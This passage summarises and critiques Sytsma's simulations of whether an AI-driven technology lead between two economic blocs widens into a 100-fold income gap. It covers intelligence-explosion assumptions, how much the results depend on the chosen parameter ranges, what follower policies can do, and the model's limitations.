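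The lead can also grow if s is negative, which means that a technology gap widens by itself. Sytsma treats this as an intelligence explosion. In the earlier illustration, this happens when the feedback (p−1)g becomes stronger than copying. Sytsma keeps the rate constant in each simulation, whereas under a power law it would rise with g.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with randomly chosen values. The head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and investment adjusted either quickly or slowly. In about 20% of runs, the competitors converged. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. The share was 39% with a three-month head start and slow investment, and 62% with a 24-month head start and fast investment. A longer head start hardly changed how often the gap widened, but it made extreme gaps more common.

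"Divergence" also includes many runs with modest results. When the lead grew but didn't reach 100-fold, the leader's income was on average only about 30% higher after 20 years.

These percentages are poor guides to what will happen, because they depend heavily on the ranges Sytsma chose. He drew the technology gap's own growth rate evenly from −0.30 to 0.50 a year, so the gap widens by itself in five eighths of the draws. The upper limit comes from estimates of how much automation could speed up software research and an assumption that a quarter of the speed-up would last after copying, but Davidson and Kokotajlo disagree about how strong copying is. Sytsma had no data for u and v either, and let each range from 0 to 1. At the midpoints, their product is 0.25. When the technology gap closes, that is about seven times the product of the two closing rates at the midpoints of their ranges.

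Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold income gap, 1,942 included an intelligence explosion. Another 80 depended on reinvestment in hardware, and two on the flywheel alone. Economic feedback can produce an extreme lead without an explosion, but it seldom did so within 20 years, even with generous ranges for u and v. Runs with an explosion took about ten years on average to reach the gap, and the others generally took longer.

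Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once the leader's income was five times its own. A medium-strength policy that restricted the leader's technology, learning and hardware together prevented a 100-fold gap in 68% of cases without an explosion and 6% of cases with one. Limiting where the leader could sell and deploy its AI prevented that gap in 15% of cases without an explosion and less than 1% of cases with one. Acting earlier generally worked better, especially against an explosion. The figures for cases without an explosion come from only about 80 runs, and the sizes of the policy effects are assumptions.

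The model probably overstates how large a lead can grow, because its followers don't copy faster as they fall further behind. Sytsma notes that if they did, some unlimited leads would instead level off at a very large but finite size. The two blocs in the model also don't trade goods or AI services, so a follower can't buy the leader's older systems, and a company like ASML can't demand a share of the gains.
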